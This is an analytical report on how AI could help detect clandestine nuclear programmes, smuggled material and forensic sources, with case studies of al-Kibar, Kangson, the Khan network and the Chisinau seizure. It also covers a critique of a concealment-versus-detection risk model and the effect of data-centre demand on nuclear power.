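The IAEA's 2025 workshop report says AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Its reasons included invented answers and a lack of real reasoning, though AI has since advanced enough to weaken the second reason. The rule is still sensible, because governments have agreed to be judged by an international body whose officials they can question. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, also says AI needs a human to make sure it is right, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts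 first AI nuclear symposium*.

Human review protects the inspected state from false alarms better than it protects everyone else from missed diversions. In the Euratom example, an inspector who reviews only the 11 flagged events can reject the harmless ones, but will not notice a mistake among the other 689. Inspectors could guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged events. A 10 per cent sample would add about 69 events, for a total of 80 instead of 700, and would let the inspectorate keep measuring how much its software misses.

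## Finding clandestine programmes from imagery, open sources and trade data

Cameras and seals can only monitor places that inspectors know about. Clandestine nuclear activity consists of work at undeclared sites and secret purchases of equipment for them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* divides the search for such sites into two steps: finding evidence that one may exist, and then resolving the suspicion. The IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for the first step and relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies, which reportedly use spies, trade records, satellite images and other open sources.

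AI can search far more images and documents than human analysts, so it should help most with finding evidence. It may help less with resolving a suspicion. That took 19 years for a reactor in Syria and has taken nearly as long for a factory in North Korea.

### Al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. The public learned of the site only after the raid. In 2008 American officials accused Syria of building a secret reactor there and released photographs taken inside the building. Syria levelled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. In 2011 the agency said the building was "very likely" to have been a reactor, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The agency still had no proof, but its board found Syria in breach of the country's safeguards agreement.

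Proof came only after Syria's government changed. In 2024 inspectors sampled three related locations and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them (Arms Control Association, 2025). The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad gave inspectors wider access, and in August 2026 they saw newly excavated cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The IAEA has now confirmed that Syria was building a reactor similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon, and had a plant to make the fuel and a place to store it (EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)*, 2026). Grossi said the reactor had been almost complete (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

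The new government also told the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the site held about seven. The IAEA's board closed its investigation on 9 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* (2026).

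No outside analyst had publicly identified the building before the raid. Once analysts knew where to look, they could find it in older satellite images and follow Syria's demolition of the remains, but the images could not show fuel rods behind a wall.

### Kangson

38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) describes North Korea's plutonium reactors as easy to identify and monitor from satellite images, whereas centrifuge plants have few features that a satellite can see. This leaves room for disagreement over whether Kangson, a walled complex near Pyongyang that North Korea began building in 2001, is an enrichment plant.

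American intelligence had monitored Kangson for more than a decade before 2018, when the researcher Ankit Panda and analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies publicly identified it as a suspected enrichment plant. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) replied that the site's context, especially its location, suggested some other purpose.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, made a fuller case against the enrichment theory in a 2020 article for 38 North. He compared Kangson with known enrichment plants and found that the main building looked more like a machine workshop and that several supporting installations seemed to be missing. He concluded that it probably made centrifuge parts. He also thought the other side had read too much into ambiguous signs. Many North Korean factories, for example, have monuments like those at Kangson, which might mark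 a visit by the country's leader. Snow melting on the roof indicated activity inside, but a workshop could also produce enough heat to melt it. Heinonen added that only an inspection could establish what Kangson was for.

A source familiar with American intelligence reporting told Reuters that there were reasons to believe Kangson was enriching uranium, but that the evidence was not conclusive, according to Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*.

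A similar disagreement arose when North Korea added an annex at Kangson in early 2024. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) judged from the floor plan, visible during construction, that the annex's small rooms suited storage, workshops or offices but not centrifuges. That August, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) noted only that Kangson shared "infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The agency could not confirm the purpose of any North Korean site without access.

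In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges. Analysts compared them with satellite images and concluded that the plant shown was probably Kangson (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*, 2024). The IAEA now calls Kangson an enrichment site, and in August 2026 it reported signs that operations had begun in its annex in January (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA*, 2026). The agency also identified a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with photographs of a visit by Kim.

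Heinonen therefore seems to have been wrong about Kangson, and 38 North about the annex, although both had argued carefully from what they could see. The most important new evidence was a set of photographs that the North Korean government chose to publish, which a government trying to keep its programme secret would not have done. IAEA inspectors have been out of the country since 2009, so they have not checked the conclusion on the ground.

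### What image models can recognise

An image model can learn to recognise buildings in satellite pictures much as the IAEA's software learned to recognise casks. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (Pritt and Chern, 2020) describes a system that uses several neural networks and each picture's metadata to sort objects and facilities into 63 classes. Its accuracy was 83 per cent overall and at least 95 per cent for 15 of the classes. At the overall rate, it would mislabel about 1,700 of 10,000 sites. Newer models should be more accurate, but even this system could have considerably shortened an analyst's list of sites to check.

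Higher accuracy of this kind would not have settled the argument about Kangson, because both sides already agreed that it was some kind of factory. To distinguish a secret enrichment plant from a workshop, a model would need many examples of secret enrichment plants, and analysts know of only a handful. Heinonen's comparison was weak for the same reason, as he had very few known plants to compare Kangson with.

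Software that looks for changes needs fewer examples. It compares each new picture of a place with earlier ones and alerts an analyst when something unusual appears, such as a new building or heavy traffic. Allison and Herzog note that commercial satellites now provide detailed images every day, and that infrared sensors can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. They say early work on analysing heat images automatically looks promising, but detection without human help remains difficult, partly because states try to hide the signs.

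North Korea began constructing the new Yongbyon building in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. Software could have flagged the construction within days. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* reported in April 2026 that the building was finished. By then, analysts widely believed it was an enrichment plant, but photographs of the interior did not appear until June. AI would have saved the most time at the start, when an analyst had to notice the site among thousands of others.

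### Papers, news and fabricated evidence

Because images reveal so little about enrichment, Heinonen recommends combining them with evidence about purchases, scientific publications, a country's industry and what its programme would need. Language models are well suited to this because they can read journals, tenders and local news in many languages and pick out people and institutions that keep appearing together. Suppose a group of metallurgists stops publishing, their institute advertises for engineers, and a construction firm announces a large contract in a remote town. Each event has an innocent explanation, but together they might help an analyst decide where to point a satellite. A model can also search thousands of journals at once for gaps like the one a Soviet physicist noticed in American journals.

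Current models can also interpret pictures, so they could suggest which building in a satellite image matches a photograph of an interior. An analyst can then check the suggestion against the building's measurements instead of relying on the model's confidence.

A language model can mislead by accurately repeating a false report, as well as by inventing facts or sources. In August 2026, before the IAEA had identified the uranium in Syria, Axios reported that American officials said it was yellowcake, a refined ore, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. The inspectors found metal fuel rods, which are much closer to use in a reactor. An accurate summary of that week's news would have included the mistake, and every article that repeated the Axios report would have looked like further confirmation. A useful system therefore has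 to trace articles to their original source and count that source once. It also has to account for the motives of sources, since Heinonen warns that intelligence leaks to the press may serve political purposes.

Fabricated images are another risk. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes making artificial pictures for a verification exercise, whose participants need realistic sites to practise on. Similar techniques could produce the faked evidence that Parada and colleagues worry about. The risk is greatest for pictures that circulate on social media. An inspectorate that buys images directly from a satellite company can check them against a second company's pictures of the same place from the same week, so a forger would have to fake both.

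A forged document is harder to check in this way, because there may be no independent copy. Investigators could waste months on it. If they accepted it and later had to withdraw their claim, the accused government could use the mistake to dismiss genuine evidence.

### The Khan network and trade data

Equipment purchases can expose a secret programme before anyone finds its site. The best-known case is the network of A. Q. Khan. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a Urenco contractor and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then built its own enrichment programme, buying much of the equipment from foreign companies. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates used similar contacts to sell designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya, with suppliers and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts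 to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

American and British intelligence had followed the network for years before they broke it up. They became suspicious without the help of an algorithm, but they had to connect many separate transactions. Allison and Herzog credit the network's exposure with prompting new ways to combine trade, shipping and company data. Combining data helps because weapons programmes can share suppliers, a pattern that someone examining only one country's purchases would miss. According to 38 North, North Korea's early enrichment programme bought vacuum equipment from European companies that had also been involved in the programmes of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan.

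Models can look for several kinds of pattern in such data:

- A country imports more of a sensitive product than its known industries seem to need.
- A shipment's description, price or route does not fit similar shipments.
- A new company shares directors, addresses or trading partners with companies that investigators already suspect.

None of these patterns is proof. A surge in imports may mean a country has opened a semiconductor factory, and an odd price may be a typing error. Links between companies also multiply quickly. If a suspected company has 50 trading partners and each of those has 50 others, up to 2,500 companies are two steps away, and nearly all are probably innocent. As with the search for diverted material, real cases are so rare that most alarms would be false. Each false alarm may delay a lawful shipment or drive away an honest company's customers.

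Allison and Herzog say that intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software on trade, financial and shipping records. They give no error rates, and the agencies themselves may not know how much the software misses. Investigators learn whether a flagged order was innocent, but they rarely examine orders the software did not flag. Models are also trained on known illicit purchases, which come from networks that were caught, and undetected networks may behave differently. Random checks of unflagged orders would help, as they would with video, but the sample might have to be very large.

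Trade data could be more useful than satellite images early in a programme, when there may be no building to photograph. Analysts can use an unusual purchase to identify which country or company to investigate, and later images may show where the equipment went.

### The race between hiding and finding

If AI improves both concealment and detection, the outcome depends on which improves faster. Allison and Herzog make the most explicit attempt to work this out. They compare concealment, P(t), with detection, D(t), to estimate how many secret weapons programmes might go undetected over ten years, starting in 2025.

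In their baseline, AI progress levels off, and concealment after t years is:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

Concealment starts at 20 and levels off below 120, while detection rises from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Concealment overtakes detection at about year 6.3, when detection is at 55, and stays ahead.

A second formula turns the gap into the chance that others detect an attempt:

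Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

When detection is far ahead, the chance is close to 100 per cent. It is 55 per cent when the two are level and falls towards 10 per cent when concealment is far ahead, because some chance of discovery always remains. (An earlier formula in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved. The one above matches the published results.)

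Allison and Herzog also assume 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. They get this by giving each of about ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. Before year 6.3 almost every attempt would fail to stay hidden. In the remaining 3.7 years about 90 per cent would succeed:

0.05 × 3.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17 undetected attempts

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 per cent.

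They repeat the calculation for the faster rates of AI progress they call "disruptive" and "transformative". They also model a large early investment that raises detection to 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3 and 82 in year 6, and makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap. Finally, they add opportunism, meaning that more governments try once concealment is well ahead, until the rate of attempts approaches four times its starting level. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

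| AI progress | Time for concealment to double at first | Usual upgrades | Large investment | Usual upgrades, with opportunism | Large investment, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

In the worst case, the expected number of attempts is 1.44, which gives a 76 per cent chance of at least one. Large investment reduces this chance only to 59 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI progresses at a moderate pace, but that very fast progress would call for limiting the technology itself and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

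### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Without opportunism, each result is roughly 0.045 multiplied by the number of years left after concealment overtakes detection. With transformative AI, that happens at about year 1.1, leaving 8.9 years and 0.40 undetected attempts. Large investment delays it by only about four months, so the result hardly changes. The model is therefore mostly a calculation of that date from assumed growth rates, and nobody has measured those rates for concealment. The rate in the transformative case is based on how fast some general AI abilities have been doubling, but AI progress in coding or mathematics does not improve a state's ability to hide a plant at the same rate.

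The results also depend on the ten-year limit. With limited AI, large investment appears to cut the risk by 98 per cent, but concealment still overtakes detection at about year 10.3. If the calculation ran for 15 years with no further upgrades, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.21 with the investment and 0.39 without it, a reduction of a little under half. In practice governments might well upgrade again, so this is a reason to continue spending rather than to forgo the initial investment.

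The ceiling of 120 on concealment, which represents the physical limits on a programme, has an even larger effect. Allison and Herzog set it at about twice the level that detection reaches with the usual upgrades, so concealment eventually overtakes detection, and the growth rate only determines when. The other ceilings they test, from 100 to 140, are also all above the 82 that detection reaches with large investment. If the ceiling were 40, concealment would never catch up, and the risk would be close to zero even with transformative AI. A low ceiling fits the view that an enrichment plant will always be fairly easy to detect, though the length of time analysts argued about Kangson might be a reason to choose a high one.

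The assumed rate of attempts is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog support it by counting the secret programmes discovered since 1991, and they get a similar rate after excluding the two that began before then. Any undiscovered programmes would raise that rate, and if the true rate were twice as high, every result without opportunism would double.

Their formula does not support their policy claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases. Without opportunism, that increase would reduce the share of attempts that stay hidden from about 90 to 85 per cent, so the risk would fall by only about 6 per cent. The minimum would have to rise much further to make a large difference.

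A single detection score also combines finding a suspicious site with establishing what it is. In Syria, foreign intelligence found the reactor before it was finished, but the IAEA could not prove what it was until a new government cooperated. More money for satellites and AI would have done little to speed up that confirmation.

Allison and Herzog propose a joint programme of governments, international inspectors and technology companies to improve detection sooner. It would offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, build prototypes of new sensors, and regularly test detection against possible new routes to a weapon. They calculate that when AI is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large. Even if their exact figures are unreliable, governments have reason to start early, since the test-ban organisation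 took 16 years to make NET-VISA the starting point for its analysts' work. Governments would also have to keep negotiating for access, because satellites and language models cannot take samples inside a building.

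## Detecting and tracing smuggled nuclear material

Smuggled nuclear material first has to be found, with the help of a radiation detector or an informant. Once police have seized it, a laboratory can analyze a sample to try to work out where it came from, which is called nuclear forensics. AI could help with both jobs. Detection has to pick out anything unusual within seconds, as it goes past, while a laboratory can take weeks but needs known material to compare the sample with.

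### What the IAEA's database records

Governments report lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359, or about 11 a year, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent was unclear in another 1,120, and the remaining 3,147 were mostly incidents such as a radioactive source being thrown out with scrap metal.

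About 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium and thorium as well as HEU and plutonium. Most seizures of weapons-usable material involved only grams. The last case involving kilograms was in 1994, according to the IAEA. That year a machinist at a Russian fuel plant stole about 3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and a relative kept it in his refrigerator while looking for buyers.

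Thieves more often take industrial or medical devices, possibly for their scrap value. The IAEA's database lists 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55 per cent took place during authorised transport, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of those cases. For comparison, the IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material travel each year, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

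The yearly totals are a poor measure of whether smuggling is getting worse. States reported 147 incidents in 2024 and 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. A country with few detectors will have few incidents to report. The most important figure, the number of successful sales, is unknown.

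### The seizure in Chisinau

On 27 June 2011 police in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, arrested six people who were trying to sell HEU. The sellers handed over a vial containing 4.4 grams of uranium oxide and claimed to have 9 kilograms, for which they wanted about $30 million, according to *Enhancing Non-Proliferation Partnerships in the Black Sea Region* (2011), a report by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Other accounts of the amount on offer range from 1 to 10 kilograms, but only the 4.4 grams ever turned up.

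The case resembled two earlier ones. Bulgarian border guards had found HEU in a car at Ruse in 1999, and French police had found some in Paris in 2001. The containers looked alike, and all three cases had links to Moldova. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation, reported that intelligence officials believed thieves had stolen a bomb's worth of uranium in Russia in the 1990s and had been showing samples to buyers ever since.

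Radiation detectors did not start any of these investigations. In Bulgaria a guard became suspicious of the driver and found a receipt for "uranium 235". The French police, acting on a tip, searched the suspect's flat and garage with detectors and found nothing, then got a reading from his van. In Moldova the police monitored calls and emails, and the supposed buyer was working for them. Officers used hand-held detectors from the IAEA in the seizure, but by then they knew whom to arrest.

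That is some evidence that informants matter more than detectors, but it is not conclusive, because detectors may deter smugglers from using guarded crossings, and deterrence leaves no record. If most cases do begin with a conversation, though, AI might help more by translating and sorting messages that police may lawfully read than by improving border alarms. It would work best on the messages of people already under suspicion, because searching everyone's would produce mostly false alarms.

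### How a detector recognises an isotope

Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation, at energies characteristic of the isotope. A common detector uses a crystal of sodium iodide, which flashes faintly when a gamma ray strikes it. The more energy the ray leaves in the crystal, the brighter the flash. *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment* (Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020) describes how an algorithm can either count the rays that arrive each second or sort them by energy into a chart called a gamma-ray spectrum. Caesium-137, for example, produces a peak at an energy of 662 kiloelectronvolts.

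Counting rays alone is an unreliable way to detect a source because background radiation is everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector normally records 2,500 rays a second. Chance makes that figure vary by about 50, the square root of 2,500. An alarm set at 2,650 would give about five false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 2,700 would cut that to about one every seven hours. But a source that adds 150 rays a second would set off the lower alarm half the time and the higher one only about one time in six.

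Detection is harder on real streets because the background radiation varies. Granite, brick and concrete contain different amounts of natural uranium, thorium and potassium, so the count can jump as a search vehicle passes from one building to the next. Rain also changes the background by washing radioactive particles out of the air. At borders, lorries carrying tiles, fertiliser or cat litter can set off alarms because their cargo is naturally radioactive. Patients being treated with medical isotopes can also set off alarms, and the brief for a public Topcoder contest, *Detecting Radiological Threats in Urban Areas*, mentions them.

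A spectrum helps because it can show what kind of source caused the rise in radiation. If an officer sees the signature of a common medical isotope, a few questions to the passenger may resolve the alarm. This saves time and keeps staff alert. Ghawaly and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms may become complacent and miss a real one.

Non-negative matrix factorisation is one way to read a spectrum automatically. The software learns a few typical background patterns and tries to reproduce each new spectrum by adding them together in different amounts. These amounts can never be negative, because a source cannot emit a negative number of rays. The software then repeats the fit with the pattern of a known isotope included. If the fit improves by much more than chance would explain, the software raises an alarm and names the isotope.

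A neural network can learn the patterns from labelled examples instead. Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, stacked several consecutive spectra into something like a picture. This let the network also use how a signal rises and falls as a vehicle drives past. For each stack, the network assigns a probability to "background" and to each of 24 types of source.

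### The urban search benchmark

American national laboratories have run contests to find out which methods work best. The first lasted from January to May 2018 and gave teams from government laboratories simulated data from a detector driving through a city. Berkeley Lab hosted the contest and won it by 1.3 points after 204 entries, with a program that used factorisation. In *RADAI*, Ghawaly, Archer and colleagues report that most of the top entries in the following year's public contest used AI, mainly deep learning. The paper describes a larger set of simulated data that the laboratories have since released.

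Bachleda and colleagues tested their networks on RADAI, a set of simulated drives through streets with parked cars, pedestrians, tunnels and rain. It has 300 drives for training and another 300 for testing, each about an hour long. The table compares their best network with factorisation, the strongest earlier method.

| Limit on false alarms | Network: sources detected | Network: sources identified | Factorisation: sources detected | Factorisation: sources identified |
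|---|---|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 43.3% | 29.5% | 41.5% | 26.3% |
| One in four hours | 21.0% | 17.4% | 33.5% | 22.3% |
| One in eight hours | 16.2% | 13.9% | 29.8% | 20.3% |

The network is slightly better when the limit on false alarms is loose and much worse when it is strict. A stricter limit keeps only the alarms with the highest confidence scores, so the network must have given high scores to some of its false alarms. Strict limits matter in practice because a city with 100 search vehicles would have about 12 false alarms an hour even if each vehicle had only one every eight hours.

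The results also vary with the kind of source. At a rate of one false alarm an hour, the network identified 31 per cent of the nuclear material and factorisation identified 21 per cent. Factorisation did better on industrial sources, identifying 58 per cent compared with the network's 39 per cent. Bachleda and colleagues suggest combining the two, which seems sensible because they have different strengths.

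These percentages do not measure the chance of catching a real smuggler. RADAI uses deliberately faint sources, chosen with the aim that existing methods would detect about half of them at one false alarm in eight hours, because obvious sources would have made the benchmark uninformative. The scoring is generous, though, since an alarm counts if it comes within 80 seconds of the vehicle's closest approach to the source. At one false alarm an hour, a few of the detections could be due to chance.

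The designers of a simulation always know where the source is, which is rarely true on a real street. Researchers also checked the earlier simulations against measurements at a National Guard base in Pennsylvania. But real detectors drift out of calibration, and a network trained on one simulated city may do worse in a real one. A convincing field trial would measure detections and false alarms over months of ordinary traffic.

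Some nuclear material is also hard to detect from a distance, whatever software is used, and the vial in Chisinau held only a few grams. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that no nuclear material is present.

### What a seized sample reveals

Once police have a sample, scientists can measure it with a good instrument for as long as necessary, which makes identifying HEU routine. An American laboratory measured uranium that Georgian police seized in 2006 at 89.451 per cent uranium-235, according to *Uranium Smuggling Case* (Sokova, Potter and Chuen, 2007). Such precise measurements can also help investigators compare seizures. The Bulgarian and French samples were about 72.65 and 72.57 per cent uranium-235, close to each other and far from the Georgian one. Both are also well below the usual weapons grade, so their similarity is less likely to be a coincidence.

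Investigators look at four main kinds of evidence:

- **Isotopes** indicate how far someone enriched the uranium and whether it has been inside a reactor.
- **Impurities**, small traces of other elements, may come from the original ore or from the chemicals and equipment that processed it.
- **Age** is the time since somebody last purified the material.
- **Particles** differ in size, shape and surface under an electron microscope, depending on the chemical process that made them.

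The age measurement works like a clock that purification sets to zero. Uranium-234, a minor isotope in every sample of HEU, decays very slowly into thorium-230. Purification removes the thorium, and new thorium then builds up at a known rate:

thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms ≈ 0.0000028 × age in years

Scientists at Livermore dated the Bulgarian sample to 30 October 1993, give or take a month. By the time of the seizure, about five and a half years later, the sample would have contained roughly 16 thorium atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234. Each month adds about a quarter of a thorium atom per million, so dating the sample to within a month requires measuring this ratio to within about 1.5 per cent. The date is also correct only if purification removed all the old thorium. If some remained, the uranium would look older than it is.

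Chemists can measure most of this without AI. Machine learning is more useful for evidence that no simple formula can describe, and the best example is the appearance of particles. Experts used to describe powders with words such as "rounded" or "plate-like", which people apply inconsistently. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise, from electron-microscope images, which chemical process produced a uranium powder.

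The measured accuracy of such a network depends heavily on how its developers test it. Suppose a laboratory makes ten powders, photographs each one 1,000 times, trains the network on nine-tenths of the pictures and tests it on the rest. The training pictures then include every powder in the test, so the network may have learned to recognise the batch, or even the microscope's settings, instead of the process that made the powder. In this sense, the 10,000 pictures are a sample of only ten powders. A fairer test would use powders made by a different laboratory and photographed with a different microscope.

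Different types of reactor leave plutonium with different mixtures of isotopes in their used fuel, so a model can learn to infer the type of reactor from the mixture. But the mixture also depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and two types of reactor can produce similar mixtures after different lengths of time. Real samples with a known history are scarce, so researchers often train these models on calculated fuel compositions. They can generate almost unlimited examples this way, but a high score on them mainly shows that the model has learned the calculation. Tracing is also harder when a plant reprocesses fuel from several reactors together, because the resulting plutonium matches none of them.

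### Matching against a small library

Investigators usually need something to compare forensic evidence with. Livermore has a classified library of radioactive particles that American officials and intelligence sources have collected around the world. Governments are reluctant to share samples because these would reveal how their plants work, so no laboratory has a complete collection.

An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish 20 plants will still name one of them when a sample comes from a 21st, and may do so with high confidence. Developers can add the answer "none of these", but they have to test it by withholding whole plants from the training data and checking whether the model gives that answer for samples from those plants.

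A bigger library would reduce this danger but increase the number of chance matches. If an unrelated sample has a 1 in 100 chance of resembling any given entry, a library of 200 entries will produce two false matches on average. A match in enrichment, impurities and production date is far more convincing than three measurements of enrichment alone.

In court, a defence lawyer can also ask who has handled a sample, how often the method is wrong and why the expert believes the result. A network's confidence score of 97 per cent does not answer the last question, and a classified library makes the comparison difficult for the defence to check. Careless handling can also weaken the evidence. Ionel Balan, the Moldovan official who first examined the Chisinau sample, expected a hoax and worked without gloves. This would hardly affect the isotopes of a powder inside a glass ampoule, but it could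 complicate a search for fingerprints or dust on the outside.

### From the plant to the thief

The Moldovan courts could convict the people selling the powder once they knew it was HEU, even without knowing who had stolen it. One middleman, a provincial lawyer, received five years in prison. The alleged leader, a former Russian officer, escaped arrest and is thought to have fled to Russia.

American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the uranium's isotopes and other evidence pointed to Mayak, a large Russian nuclear complex in the Urals. Analyzing the powder can show which plant made it, but not whether a worker stole it, an officer sold it or a government approved the sale. The production date also doesn't establish when the theft happened, which could have been at any time between 1993 and the first seizure in 1999.

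Forensics also cannot establish that the sellers had any more uranium. Livermore scientists noticed that the Bulgarian ampoule resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples from particular production runs. Matthew Bunn told the Center for Public Integrity that a thief could have swept hundreds of such samples into a suitcase. Somebody may also have stolen only a few and been using them to advertise a stockpile that does not exist. Matching samples would be expected in either case, so they cannot show whether the officials who fear that a bomb's worth is missing are right.

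Only Russia could settle much of this, by checking its records and questioning its staff. It has not supplied the information or acknowledged that anything is missing. Its records from the early 1990s may not help much, because some plants had no computerised database of how much material they held.

### Whether tracing deters states

Some governments hope that nuclear forensics will prevent transfers of nuclear material as well as trace their source, because a ruler who armed terrorists would fear being identified, as Bunn argues. In 2010 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, proposed that leaders who transfer nuclear material to terrorist groups be tried in an international court (Taipei Times, 2010).

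The argument is reasonable for a deliberate transfer. It does not require certainty, because a ruler who might lose power or be bombed would probably not accept a 50 per cent chance of exposure. For the same reason, AI that raised the chance from 60 to 80 per cent might change little. Rulers who fear retaliation would already hold back at 60 per cent, and 80 per cent would not deter a ruler who expects other governments to do nothing. Such a ruler can take some encouragement from the Moldova case, in which American officials believed they knew which plant the uranium came from but still could not get answers.

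Theft is different because nobody in power has made a decision that a threat could change. Other governments could announce that they will hold a state responsible for its material however it got out. This would give the state a strong reason to guard the material well, but also a reason to conceal a loss, even though an early warning could help other countries find the material before anyone used it. Governments could reduce this problem by promising to treat a state that promptly reports a theft far more leniently than one that hides it.

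Relying on tracing would be most dangerous after a nuclear explosion, when leaders would want to know within days who was responsible. A laboratory might be 90 per cent sure which plant the material came from but have no idea how it left. That would justify demanding access and records from the country concerned, but not a retaliatory strike. An AI system could increase the danger if it produced an answer before chemists had finished their measurements. Governments that want to rely on tracing would do better to agree in advance which laboratories should repeat the analysis, and to give those laboratories reference samples before anyone is under suspicion.

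## AI-driven demand for nuclear power

AI could also affect proliferation by increasing demand for nuclear power. The data centres that run AI need a great deal of electricity, and technology companies have signed contracts with owners and developers of nuclear reactors to get some of it. If those contracts lead to more enrichment plants, new kinds of fuel or reactors in more countries, they could change who has access to fissile material.

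### What the technology companies have bought

The table lists the best-known agreements signed between September 2024 and January 2026. All are for plants in the United States.

| Buyer and supplier | Date | Plant | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Constellation | June 2025 | Clinton, Illinois | 1.1 GW | Running |
| Amazon and Talen | June 2025 | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | up to 1.9 GW | Running |
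| Meta and Vistra | January 2026 | Three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2.6 GW | Running; includes 0.4 GW from upgrades |
| Microsoft and Constellation | September 2024 | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 0.8 GW | Restart |
| Google and NextEra | October 2025 | Duane Arnold, Iowa | 0.6 GW | Restart |
| Google and Kairos Power | October 2024 | Several small reactors | up to 0.5 GW by 2035 | Not yet built |
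| Amazon and X-energy | October 2024 | Several small reactors | about 5 GW by 2039 | Not yet built |
| Meta and TerraPower | January 2026 | Up to eight reactors | up to 2.8 GW | Not yet built |
| Meta and Oklo | January 2026 | Campus in Ohio | 1.2 GW | Not yet built |

Running plants account for about 5.6 gigawatts (GW) of this capacity, restarts for 1.4 GW and unbuilt reactors for about 9.5 GW. A contract with a running plant mainly changes who buys its electricity, although it may also keep the plant open. Restarts and upgrades together add less than 2 GW. Most of the figures for unbuilt reactors are upper limits, and buyers may never take up some of their options.

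Money from Meta, a data-centre company, is helping to pay for uranium centrifuges. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) reports that in November Oklo agreed to buy enough high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) from Centrus to run up to five reactors for several years, with deliveries starting in 2029. Meta is paying Oklo in advance for electricity, which supports the fuel purchase, and Oklo is paying Centrus in advance, which helps Centrus build more enrichment capacity.

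### AI's share of nuclear growth

AI is a small part of why nuclear power is growing worldwide. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. China is building about half of the roughly 70 reactors now under construction, under a long-standing state programme. Other governments want nuclear power to cut carbon emissions or, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, to depend less on imported gas.

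In December 2023, nine months before Microsoft's agreement, more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Tripling it would take roughly 800 GW of new capacity, of which the unbuilt reactors in the table would supply a little over 1 per cent.

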